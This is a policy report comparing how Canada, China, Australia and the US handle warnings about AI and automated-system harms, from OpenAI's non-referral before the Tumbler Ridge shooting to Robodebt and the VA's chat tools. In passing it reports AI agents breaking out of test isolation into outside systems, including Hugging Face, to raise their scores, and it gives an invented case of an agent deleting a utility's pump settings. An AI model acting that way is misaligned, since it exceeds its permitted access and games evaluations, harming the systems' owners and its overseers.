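| Evidence of a plan | Reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning" | The user need not have discussed a target, means and timing |
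| Result for this account | Banned, with no referral | OpenAI says it would refer the account |

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral rules "over the past several months", so the company may have adopted the looser test before the shooting. If it did, rechecking accounts banned under the old test might have brought this one to the police in time. O'Leary did not mention any such check. OpenAI has since reviewed old test runs for misbehaving agents, as Australia learned, and it could also review recent bans whenever it changes the criteria.

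### Ottawa's response

Solomon and the ministers for public safety, justice and culture met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa on 24 February. The ministers later called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government might tighten the law if OpenAI did not change its safety protocols, The Logic reported.

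O'Leary's letter followed two days later. At the ministers' request, she promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. She also said OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, periodically reassess the settings of its automated filters, and point users in distress to local helplines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Solomon in March and also met British Columbia's premier, David Eby, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*. In April Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

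The direct contact should save time once OpenAI decides to call, but the company still makes that decision. No federal or provincial office was responsible for receiving such reports or for checking how companies choose which ones to make. Solomon could summon OpenAI to a meeting, but he had no legal power over its referrals. Canada's private-sector privacy law allows but does not require a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

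*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief by Owen and Hayes from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, calls on Ottawa to bring chatbots under online safety law immediately. Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI* quotes Helen Hayes as saying that "internal flagging without a clear, legally defined escalation path is insufficient."

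The government asked an expert panel whether companies should have to report imminent threats of violence, and introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission of Canada to enforce new rules for online services (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026). The commission could fine AI companies (Osman and Patriquin, *Online harms bill would give new regulator power to slap massive fines*, 2026). CKOM reports that chatbot companies would also have a duty to act "responsibly" and would need crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence.

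A crisis protocol could mean showing the user a helpline number, alerting a human reviewer or calling the police, so its effect depends on which of these it requires. Even if the bill leaves referrals to companies' judgement, the commission could be useful, provided it can ask companies how often they decline to refer users and why. It would be less suited to taking urgent calls, especially overnight.

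A legal duty to report might also change little. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian Press that a statutory baseline for reporting would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI says it already had (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). A law that copied the 2025 test would have allowed OpenAI not to report the account.

### The inquest and the lawsuits

British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered a public inquest on 3 March, with a jury that can recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. The BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026) says no date will be set until investigators have finished. The inquest will examine how mental health services and public safety systems work together and how the shooter got her guns, according to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*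 (2026). Baidwan has said he cannot compel OpenAI, an American company, to take part, if Particle's summary, *B.C. Orders Coroner's Inquest Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting*, is accurate.

An American court can require OpenAI to hand over internal messages from June 2025 if the lawsuits over the shooting get far enough, and the public may then learn who overruled whom. Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that the parents of a wounded girl brought the first lawsuit on 9 March. More families sued in April, and the 30 complaints filed in September went to a federal court in San Francisco. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province also sued in September, accusing OpenAI of failing to notify the authorities.

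The province could still lose. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the lawyer Lee calls the province's legal theory new and the obstacles real. But the lawsuits may increase referrals whatever the result, because companies will refer more often if they fear a huge claim for staying silent and hardly any claim for an unnecessary referral.

### A hypothetical calculation

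Many of those calls would be mistaken, because attacks of this kind are so rare that even a very accurate filter mostly flags harmless people. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in one country, and ten of them will write about a serious attack in their chats and then attempt it within a year. An automated filter flags nine of the ten. It also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless users, or about 10,000 people, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct.

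Human reviewers then read all the flagged chats. Under a strict threshold, they dismiss 99% of the harmless users but also one of the nine attackers. They dismiss none of the attackers if the threshold is looser, but then they dismiss only 95% of the harmless users.

| | Filter alone | Strict review | Looser review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred to police | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Harmless users referred to police | 10,000 | 100 | 500 |
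| Harmless users per attacker | About 1,100 | 12.5 | About 56 |

Under the looser review, the police would receive reports about one more attacker and 400 more people who were never going to hurt anyone. They would still have to identify the attacker and stop the attack.

An extra 400 referrals a year seems manageable for a whole country's police, since it is about one a day. Police already deal with many worthless tips, such as the one Claude sent to Philadelphia. But a small detachment might struggle if it received several in a week.

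The harm to the 400 people is a stronger objection. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement causes people and their families. A visit from armed officers can go badly when someone is in a mental health crisis. Some of the 400 would be novelists or angry teenagers, and others would be people who had asked a chatbot for help getting rid of frightening thoughts. If such people learn that confiding in ChatGPT may bring the police, some will stop, and others will move to a model that runs on their own computer, where nobody reviews their conversations.

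Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, objects to using online harms law to deal with private chats. Owen and Hayes also raise concerns about privacy and Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They would rather have rules on how companies design chatbots than rely mainly on reports afterwards. Better design might have made ChatGPT less of a companion to someone fixated on shootings, but it would not have given the police any information.

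Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. His reason was that the only people looking at the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

OpenAI's test combines the decision to tell anyone with the decision to send officers, and there is a good case for separating them. The threshold for telling someone could be lower if the recipient checked each report against what the authorities already knew before sending officers. If one in 20 of the 500 harmless users in the calculation also had a history of police calls and access to guns, officers would visit 25 of them instead of 500. Such a check would probably have flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, but it would miss an attacker with no history. Officials would also still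 read the private messages of hundreds of innocent people, so a law would need strict limits on how long they could keep those messages.

OpenAI sends reports of child abuse material to an American clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whose staff review them and forward them to law enforcement. It made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Canada could set up a similar desk for threats of violence, which would spare companies from working out which police force to call. The work would be harder because someone would have to judge what the writer of a violent message intends, whereas an abuse image is usually illegal in itself and software can match it to known copies.

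Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement worldwide between July and September 2026. O'Leary says hundreds of millions of people use its products. At 400 million users, that would be about one referral for every two million users, far fewer than even the strict review in the calculation would produce. This suggests that OpenAI could lower its threshold somewhat without overwhelming anyone. But the company has not disclosed which countries received the referrals or how many led to charges. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including either detail.

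## China: reporting deadlines measured in hours

OpenAI's staff had to judge for themselves whether the Tumbler Ridge account was dangerous enough to report. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents leave less to judgement. They sort incidents into four grades, largely by numerical thresholds, and give the affected organisation one to four hours to tell the authorities. The rules cover AI only when an AI system causes a cyber incident.

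The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued its cybersecurity incident reporting measures in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the main duties to report come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. The measures explain how to carry out those duties.

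The measures define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and applications on it, and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. An incident does not need an attacker, since the CAC's explanation, in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), lists software defects among the possible causes. If an AI agent wrecks the systems of the company operating it, that company must therefore report the damage as it would a hacker's, without first working out whether anyone intended it.

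### The four grades

An annex to the measures sets the thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) explains that meeting any one of them is enough to put an incident in that grade. These are some examples:

| | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure stops completely | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |
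| Critical infrastructure loses its main functions | Over 30 minutes | Over 3 hours | Over 24 hours |
| People who lose essential services | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |
| People whose personal information leaks | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | Over 20 million yuan | Over 100 million yuan |

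Anything less serious is "general", the fourth grade. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) also sets out the political thresholds in detail. An incident at a city government's website is "relatively major" if it spreads harmful information that people repost 1,000 times, the same grade as a leak of a million people's data.

Lawyers disagree about whether organisations must report general incidents. Latham & Watkins think they must. But Yang points out that the official reporting website offers only the top three grades. The English text in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* also limits the duty to those three. The narrower reading is probably right, and it would exclude many incidents involving AI agents. The Medicare intrusion, for example, interrupted no service and is not known to have exposed any patient records.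 In China it would probably have been a general incident, unless officials had used one of the catch-all clauses about threats to national security.

### Who reports to whom

The route depends on who runs the affected network:

| Affected organisation | First report goes to | Deadline | Onward report, for the top two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | The government department that protects that sector's infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour | To the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
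| Central Party or government body | Its own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | To the national CAC within 1 hour |
| Any other network operator | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | To the national CAC within 1 hour, and to other provincial departments at the same time |

On paper, the national CAC learns of a major incident within 90 minutes, three hours or five hours, depending on the route. The measures set deadlines for officials as well as companies, and hold agencies accountable if they fail to comply. Similar rules might have helped in Australia, where nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it.

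The reporting deadline would not have helped during the 54 days before anyone noticed the intrusion. Latham & Watkins think the reporting period probably starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident, and the CBL translation says so directly.

The first report can be short. The operator has to identify the organisation and system, state what happened and when, and describe the damage and the response so far. An operator that does not yet know the cause can report it later, but sources differ on the deadline. CBL's translation gives 24 hours, Yang and Latham & Watkins read the text as "promptly" or something close to it, and the form on the official website allows 72 hours. Companies will probably follow the form. A final report on causes, damage, responsibility and lessons is due within 30 days of the end of the incident. For comparison, the shortest deadline for a first report under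 the EU's AI rules is two days.

All these reports can go through one service, known by its hotline number, 12387. The service also takes reports through a website, email, fax and a mini-program on the messaging app WeChat, and members of the public can use it too.

### An invented outage

Suppose a water company in a city of two million people lets an AI agent maintain the computers that control its pumps. The authorities have designated the company as critical infrastructure. At 2 a.m. the agent deletes a settings file that it mistakes for an unused one. Every pump stops, and 400,000 people lose water.

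The night engineer notices the incident at 2.05. It already counts as "relatively major" because more than 100,000 people have lost an essential service, so the company has until 3.05 to tell the police and the department that protects water infrastructure. It tells them at 2.40. The department has no deadline for passing on an incident of this grade.

Soon after 3.00, the outage has lasted more than an hour, so the incident becomes major. The company sends an update at 3.10, and the department has until 3.40 to tell the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. The pumps restart at 5.30, before the outage lasts six hours, which would have made the incident particularly major.

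National officials have therefore known for almost two hours that a city has no water. They do not know that an AI agent is responsible, because the engineers still suspect a failed server. In Yang's translation, the official form has questions about the type and cause of the incident but none about AI. The next afternoon somebody reads the agent's logs, and the company sends a supplementary report.

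The CAC also regulates AI, so it could do more with that report than an ordinary cyber agency could. But the measures do not specify who should find out whether other water companies use the same agent, or who can order its developer to withdraw it. They apply to suppliers only through contracts, in which an operator must require the firms that maintain or secure its systems to tell it about incidents and help with its reports.

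If the same agent had taken down a furniture chain's online shop for a day, at a cost of 3 million yuan, the incident would have been classed as general. On the narrower reading, the chain would not have had to report it.

### AI harms that are not cyber incidents

The reporting measures do not apply to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, because it damages no network. They also do not cover a hiring tool that rejects women or a user's messages about a planned shooting. They would not cover an agent that broke its limits inside a developer's laboratory if staff stopped it before it did any damage.

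Attacks on foreign companies may also fall outside the measures. Latham & Watkins read the "negative effect" in the definition as an effect on China's public interest, so a Chinese developer whose agents broke into an American company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, might not have to report it to the CAC under these rules. Even when the victim is Chinese, the duty to report seems to fall mainly on the victim, which may not know what happened. The measures encourage other organisations to report serious incidents, and the form has space for a reporter from outside the affected organisation, but a developer that didn't report would probably not be breaking the rules.

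Other rules cover some of these harms. A 2023 regulation requires generative AI providers to report illegal content they find their services producing. China's network data regulations require companies to report a product flaw within 24 hours if it threatens national security or the public interest, according to Latham & Watkins. This is China's closest equivalent to a duty to report near misses. It might have applied to the water company's agent if someone had noticed, before the pumps stopped, that it kept deleting files. For companion chatbots, regulators have relied on prevention. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes one such measure, a ban on virtual partners for minors.

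### Rules written for AI

China has no general AI law. Its legislature has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws, and the newsletter AI Safety in China cites the October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law as an example. The new clause provides for state support for AI research and closer monitoring of risks, but it does not require companies to report anything.

In February 2025 the Communist Party and the government replaced a national emergency plan from 2005. The new plan lists "artificial intelligence security" as an area to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Three days after the plan came out, the Party's leaders classed AI risks under public security at a study session, together with disaster prevention and food safety, AI Safety in China reports.

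AI is on a monitoring list, but the text in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》* does not name AI among the accidents it covers. Those include cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, as well as fires and nuclear accidents. An AI emergency would probably have to enter the system as one of these. One advantage is that officials would recognise the grades, because China's law on emergencies uses the same four for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics.

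The most detailed instructions for AI incidents are in an emergency guide for generative AI services, issued in September 2025 by TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) says the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and ranks their severity by factors such as the importance of the affected service and business losses. The guide is broader than the reporting measures because it covers harmful content, such as a chatbot's explanation of hacking techniques. But it is only guidance, and AI Safety in China notes that it does not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models.

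TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) came closer to addressing those risks. It mentions models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. It names no company, but the description fits the Hugging Face breach well. It also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could start a cyberattack by itself and, in a severe case, cause a large incident without warning. It calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

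The framework is not binding. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng describes it as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. TC260 grades the risk of an AI system in advance, by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, whereas the CAC, under the reporting measures, grades the damage after an incident. A very risky agent could therefore cause an incident that is only "general", and the provincial office might never hear of it.

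Rules on AI agents followed during 2026, and they deal mainly with prevention. In May the CAC and two other agencies published a policy on agents, and Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) quotes its official definition. The same article describes a newer national plan that calls for officials to assess agents and keep a register of them. In November the industry ministry issued a notice on phones and other devices with preinstalled agents. According to Zhou's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), the notice calls for risk assessments and for experts to review upgrades before users receive them. Expert review might catch a dangerous update, but the CAC would still need someone to report any that reached users.

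### Benefits and costs of the deadlines

Numerical criteria make an incident's grade easier to defend, especially when someone has to assign it in the middle of the night. The water company's engineer only has to establish whether the outage has lasted ten minutes or affected 100,000 people, rather than judge whether it is "serious". A junior official can check the answer, and a manager who would prefer to wait has less basis for delaying the report. Short deadlines also give the authorities a chance to help while the damage is still spreading.

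PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) counts the deadlines among the strictest in the world. With deadlines this short, early reports will often be wrong or nearly empty. In a small company, the person filling in the form may also be the one who should be restarting the pumps. Allowing a partial first report helps, as long as officials treat the first explanation as provisional. Otherwise they may look for the wrong problem, as they would have if they had spent the night asking other water companies about failed servers.

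Fixed thresholds also give companies an incentive to report figures just below them. Many of the figures are the company's own estimates, and in the first few hours a loss of 4.8 million yuan is hard to distinguish from one of 5.2 million. A company might also be slow to decide that it has "become aware" of an incident.

In China, if a late, missing, false or concealed report leads to serious harm, both the company and the individuals responsible face heavier punishment. According to Yang, the maximum fine under the privacy law is 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. The authorities may reduce or waive penalties for an operator that had reasonable protections, limited the damage and reported according to the rules.

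The safe harbour applies only to reports made on time. An engineer who finds an outage at 2.05 and remembers the rule at 4.00 has missed the one-hour deadline. Reporting then means admitting the delay with no promise of leniency, and the engineer may face a personal penalty. Some people will say nothing or record a later time of discovery. A smaller penalty reduction for late but voluntary reports would give them a reason to report.

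### How much is known about the system in practice

Outsiders know about the reporting system mostly from the text of its rules and from law firms that advise companies on compliance. There is little public evidence of how many reports arrive, how many are on time, or whether an early report has ever limited the damage. No AI incident is publicly known to have been classified under the four grades.

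This makes comparisons with other countries easy to get wrong. For example, the five hours in China is a rule, while the nine days in Australia is what happened in practice. Australia's rules also set a short deadline of 12 hours for significant incidents at critical infrastructure. Outsiders know about the unread email at Services Australia because a minister tabled the documents. The public would be much less likely to find out if a provincial cyberspace office in China left a report untouched for a day and a half.

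Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, says in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that routine testing of AI safeguards is incomplete and that coordination across fields such as data security and privacy needs to improve. Wang was discussing AI governance in general, but incident reporting has a similar coordination problem. Sector rules apply on top of the CAC's, and the industry ministry has its own four-grade plan for data security incidents, so a telecoms company may have to report one event through two systems.

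The measures don't require the CAC to publish what it learns, even in summary, so companies may never hear about a fault that another has already reported. The CAC could publish a yearly summary, anonymised like the one California's officials will receive, without revealing any company's secrets. If the summary gave the number of incidents in each grade, the share that involved AI and the share reported on time, outsiders would get a first idea of whether organisations meet the deadlines.

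## Automated systems that governments run themselves: Robodebt and the Veterans Affairs chat tools

Like Britain's AISI, a government agency that runs its own automated system holds the records and can switch the system off. But a warning still has to reach someone who has the authority to switch it off and is willing to do so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded money that many welfare recipients did not owe, this took five years. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), inspectors found in January 2026 that clinicians were using AI chat tools but nobody had a formal way to track the risks to patients.

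Robodebt has ended, and it applied fixed arithmetic that officials had chosen, so it was automation rather than AI. It is still useful here because the warnings failed for reasons that had little to do with the technology.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's records usually cover a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, compared the two by computer. If they did not match and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit from the result, a method called income averaging.

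In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 that fortnight. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 and correctly receives the full benefit. Her earnings for the year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| While Mia was on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
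|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits often don't have. Officials had used it before, but they generally looked for payslips or asked employers first. Under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. By late 2016 DHS was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

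DHS also added a 10% penalty to many debts, which would bring Mia's to $6,435. To charge the penalty, the department needed evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. Internal lawyers seem to have assumed that a debt produced by averaging was itself proof of that failure, according to passages of the royal commission's report reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia.

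### Five years of warnings

DHS set out the main features of the scheme in an internal paper in June 2014, according to LSJ, the magazine of the New South Wales Law Society. The paper did not identify the law as an obstacle. In October DHS described the idea to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. DSS asked its lawyers for advice, and in November they replied that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The royal commission found no evidence that DSS told DHS this at the time, and DHS developed the proposal alone.

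DSS knew what DHS was planning and that the plan was unlawful, so it could see the problem without information from anyone else. It then collected more legal advice. In January 2017 its own lawyers wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that it was not, and DSS did not have that advice finalised.

Meanwhile, recipients were challenging their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and from 2017 its members repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove that someone owed money. These first-tier decisions were private, and each settled only one person's case. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's finding that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning" and kept averaging. If either department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, the cases would have become public. Neither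 did, so the departments gave up a few debts and avoided a public ruling on the rest.

Frontline staff could easily see the error because they spoke to people who had received the letters. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of DHS about people the department was asking to repay money they did not owe. An officer like Taylor might correct individual cases, but she could not change how the system calculated debts.

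The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017 and reported in April. The report recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not say whether averaging was lawful, so ministers and officials could cite it in defending the scheme. The royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission also criticised the office. Even a tougher report could not have forced DHS to stop, because the Ombudsman can only make recommendations.

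Legal action finally forced the government to change the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid brought two test cases in 2019. The government withdrew the debt in the first case, but the second continued. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and conceded the second case eight days later.

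The scheme continued even though the problem had been detected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that might have prevented it from continuing "but did not or could not". The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so anyone who accepted a warning would also have had to explain the shortfall. In the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, describes "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light, and a better reporting form would have done little to prevent that.

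### Refunds, compensation and later inquiries

When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion (about US$1.3 billion at the time) from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled the debts and refunded the money. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 a person.

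The royal commission then showed how much officials had known. Lawyers for the victims used this evidence to seek more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

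Several of the commission's 57 recommendations concern warnings. The commission called for a system to identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to departments' attention, according to The Canberra Times, and a body to monitor automated decisions across government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The monitoring body is the more important proposal, because DHS already knew about the tribunal's decisions. Such a body could have asked how many times DHS had lost on the same point. To stop the scheme, the body would also have needed the power to suspend it or take it to court.

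The commission referred some people for further investigation. In March 2026, after an inquiry without public hearings, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published a report of more than 440 pages on six of them. The report came more than eleven years after the first legal advice.

### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The VA runs a national network of hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. It offers staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patients' information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in details from an appointment, ask for a draft note and copy the result into the patient's record.

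The VA's inspector general, an independent watchdog within the department, opened a national review on 14 October 2025. Inspectors interviewed leaders of the offices responsible for AI, information technology and patient safety, and later also examined policies, internal messages and minutes of meetings. A government shutdown interrupted them for more than three weeks. They considered their first finding urgent enough to publish before the review was complete, and VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short memorandum, appeared on 15 January. (VHA is the Veterans Health Administration, the part of the department that provides care.)

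The inspectors found that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Its AI work in health care depended on an informal collaboration between the department's chief AI officer and the acting head of its National AI Institute, which had three staff. The two officials had given clinicians the tools without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, which oversees VHA's safety programmes. The centre's AI lead told inspectors that patient safety staff should be involved "even for awareness", but reported only one meeting about AI with the digital health office.

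The memorandum described a potential risk and did not identify any patient harmed by the tools. In the OECD's terms this was an AI hazard, and it was unusual for officials to warn of one before an incident. But the full report in June, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), gives reason to doubt that anyone would have recognised an incident if one had occurred.

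VHA has a system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. Inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The system had no category for AI, and VHA could not tell afterwards which records a chat tool had helped to write, so the lack of reports may not mean that the tools had caused no trouble.

Suppose a chat tool summarises a patient's history and leaves out a penicillin allergy. Another doctor relies on the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a reaction. A nurse correctly reports a medication error. If the same thing happens at four other hospitals, the patient safety centre will see five medication errors among thousands. In 2025 the centre asked for AI to be one of the listed causes, but VHA shares the reporting system with the Defense Health Agency, and the two agencies had not made a formal decision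 by the time of the review.

Inspectors could not measure how widely clinicians used the Veterans Affairs chat tools. An online forum for VA GPT had almost 11,000 active users over 90 days, though not all of them were clinicians. Staff also used an application to share 135 prompts (the instructions they give the tool), which nobody at the centre of the department was checking. Of these, 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes or summarising care.

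The inspectors cite research on AI-written medical notes to show what might go wrong. About 1.5% of the sentences were hallucinations, or made-up information, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about seven potentially serious errors per 1,000 sentences. If they were spread at random, roughly one 20-sentence note in eight would contain at least one. VHA was not measuring its own rate, which could be quite different because it depends on the model and the prompt. Clinicians should also catch some errors before signing.

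### Two similar tools under different rules

VHA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. The department classed this tool as "high-impact", a federal category that requires safeguards such as testing before use and continued monitoring. It did not class VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, although clinicians were using them for much the same job.

The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. The VA Office of Inspector General rejects the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than find existing pages. That seems right for notes and summaries. A doctor can check a search result by opening the source, but can only find what a summary left out by reading the whole record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

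Still, it is hard to classify a general-purpose tool. One employee may use Copilot Chat to reword an email and another to summarise a cancer patient's treatment. The inspectors themselves used it to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, and then checked its output against the sources. Applying every safeguard to every use would be excessive. It would make more sense to classify the clinical uses separately, and the inspectors' recommendations point that way. They asked the VA to:

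- define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them;
- consider adapting the scribe's safeguards for chat tools;
- build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to report AI-related events.

The department replied on 19 May. It agreed with the second and third recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the first. The target date for all three is April 2027. The department had already given the patient safety centre a seat on a subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre was planning to add an AI category to the error-reporting system. A working group will write rules on testing, monitoring and training, with penalties for inappropriate use.

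The memorandum therefore reached people who could act, and they began to do so within months, which is much better than DHS managed. But the plan will not be complete until 15 months after the first warning, and it does not suspend clinical use in the meantime. The two offices that left out the patient safety centre also co-chair the working group. Those offices know the tools best, but the centre should help decide whether clinicians may use them, not only how staff report errors.

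### The US rules for federal agencies

The high-impact category comes from M-25-21, a memorandum that Vought (2025), director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent to federal agencies on 3 April 2025. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires every agency to appoint a chief AI officer. The largest agencies must also have an AI governance board, led by the department's second-ranking official, with members from fields such as law, privacy, civil rights and cybersecurity. National security systems are exempt.

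AI counts as high-impact, even if a human is involved, when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, deciding eligibility for benefits, detecting benefit fraud and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks one of these uses is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the official.

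Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses of AI. They must test the AI before deployment, monitor it afterwards, train its operators, ensure human oversight and offer affected people a timely human review. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review a written assessment of its effects, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. If a use does not meet these requirements, the agency must safely stop it.

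This is a power to stop a system, and DHS had nothing like it. But the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if complying with it would make people less safe overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, tell OMB within 30 days, renew the waiver every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer approves them.

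The same officer is supposed to promote AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls the officers "change agents and AI advocates". An advocate may understand a system better than an outside inspector, but may also be slow to call for its withdrawal. In M-25-21, Vought also tells agencies to let officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level. A VA leader cited almost the same principle to inspectors when explaining the light oversight of the chat tools. But Vought also asks for safeguards in proportion to the risk, so the VA could have been stricter without breaking the rules.

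The memorandum requires agencies to tell OMB about waivers but not about harm, so an agency could withdraw a dangerous system without any other agency learning why. Its definition of AI also excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". An American version of Robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26, would therefore not count as AI, even though the memorandum presumes that AI used to check eligibility for benefits is high-impact.

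If Robodebt had counted, testing might well have exposed the error. Officials could have compared the averaged debts in a few hundred past cases with payslips and seen that many were false. But they might not have stopped the scheme, since the Department of Social Services had similar information in 2014.

### Australia's policy

Version 2.0 of Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation*. The policy binds most federal departments and agencies, but not the defence and intelligence organisations.

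Each agency must appoint at least one "accountable official", who is responsible for carrying out the policy, and each significant use of AI must have a named owner. The agency keeps a register of these uses and sends it every six months to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which coordinates government technology. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* also requires officials to email the DTA when they decide to deploy a high-risk use, but says this notification is not meant to prevent them from going ahead. The DTA therefore gets an overview like the one OMB gets from American agencies' yearly inventories, but the agency that runs a system decides whether to stop it.

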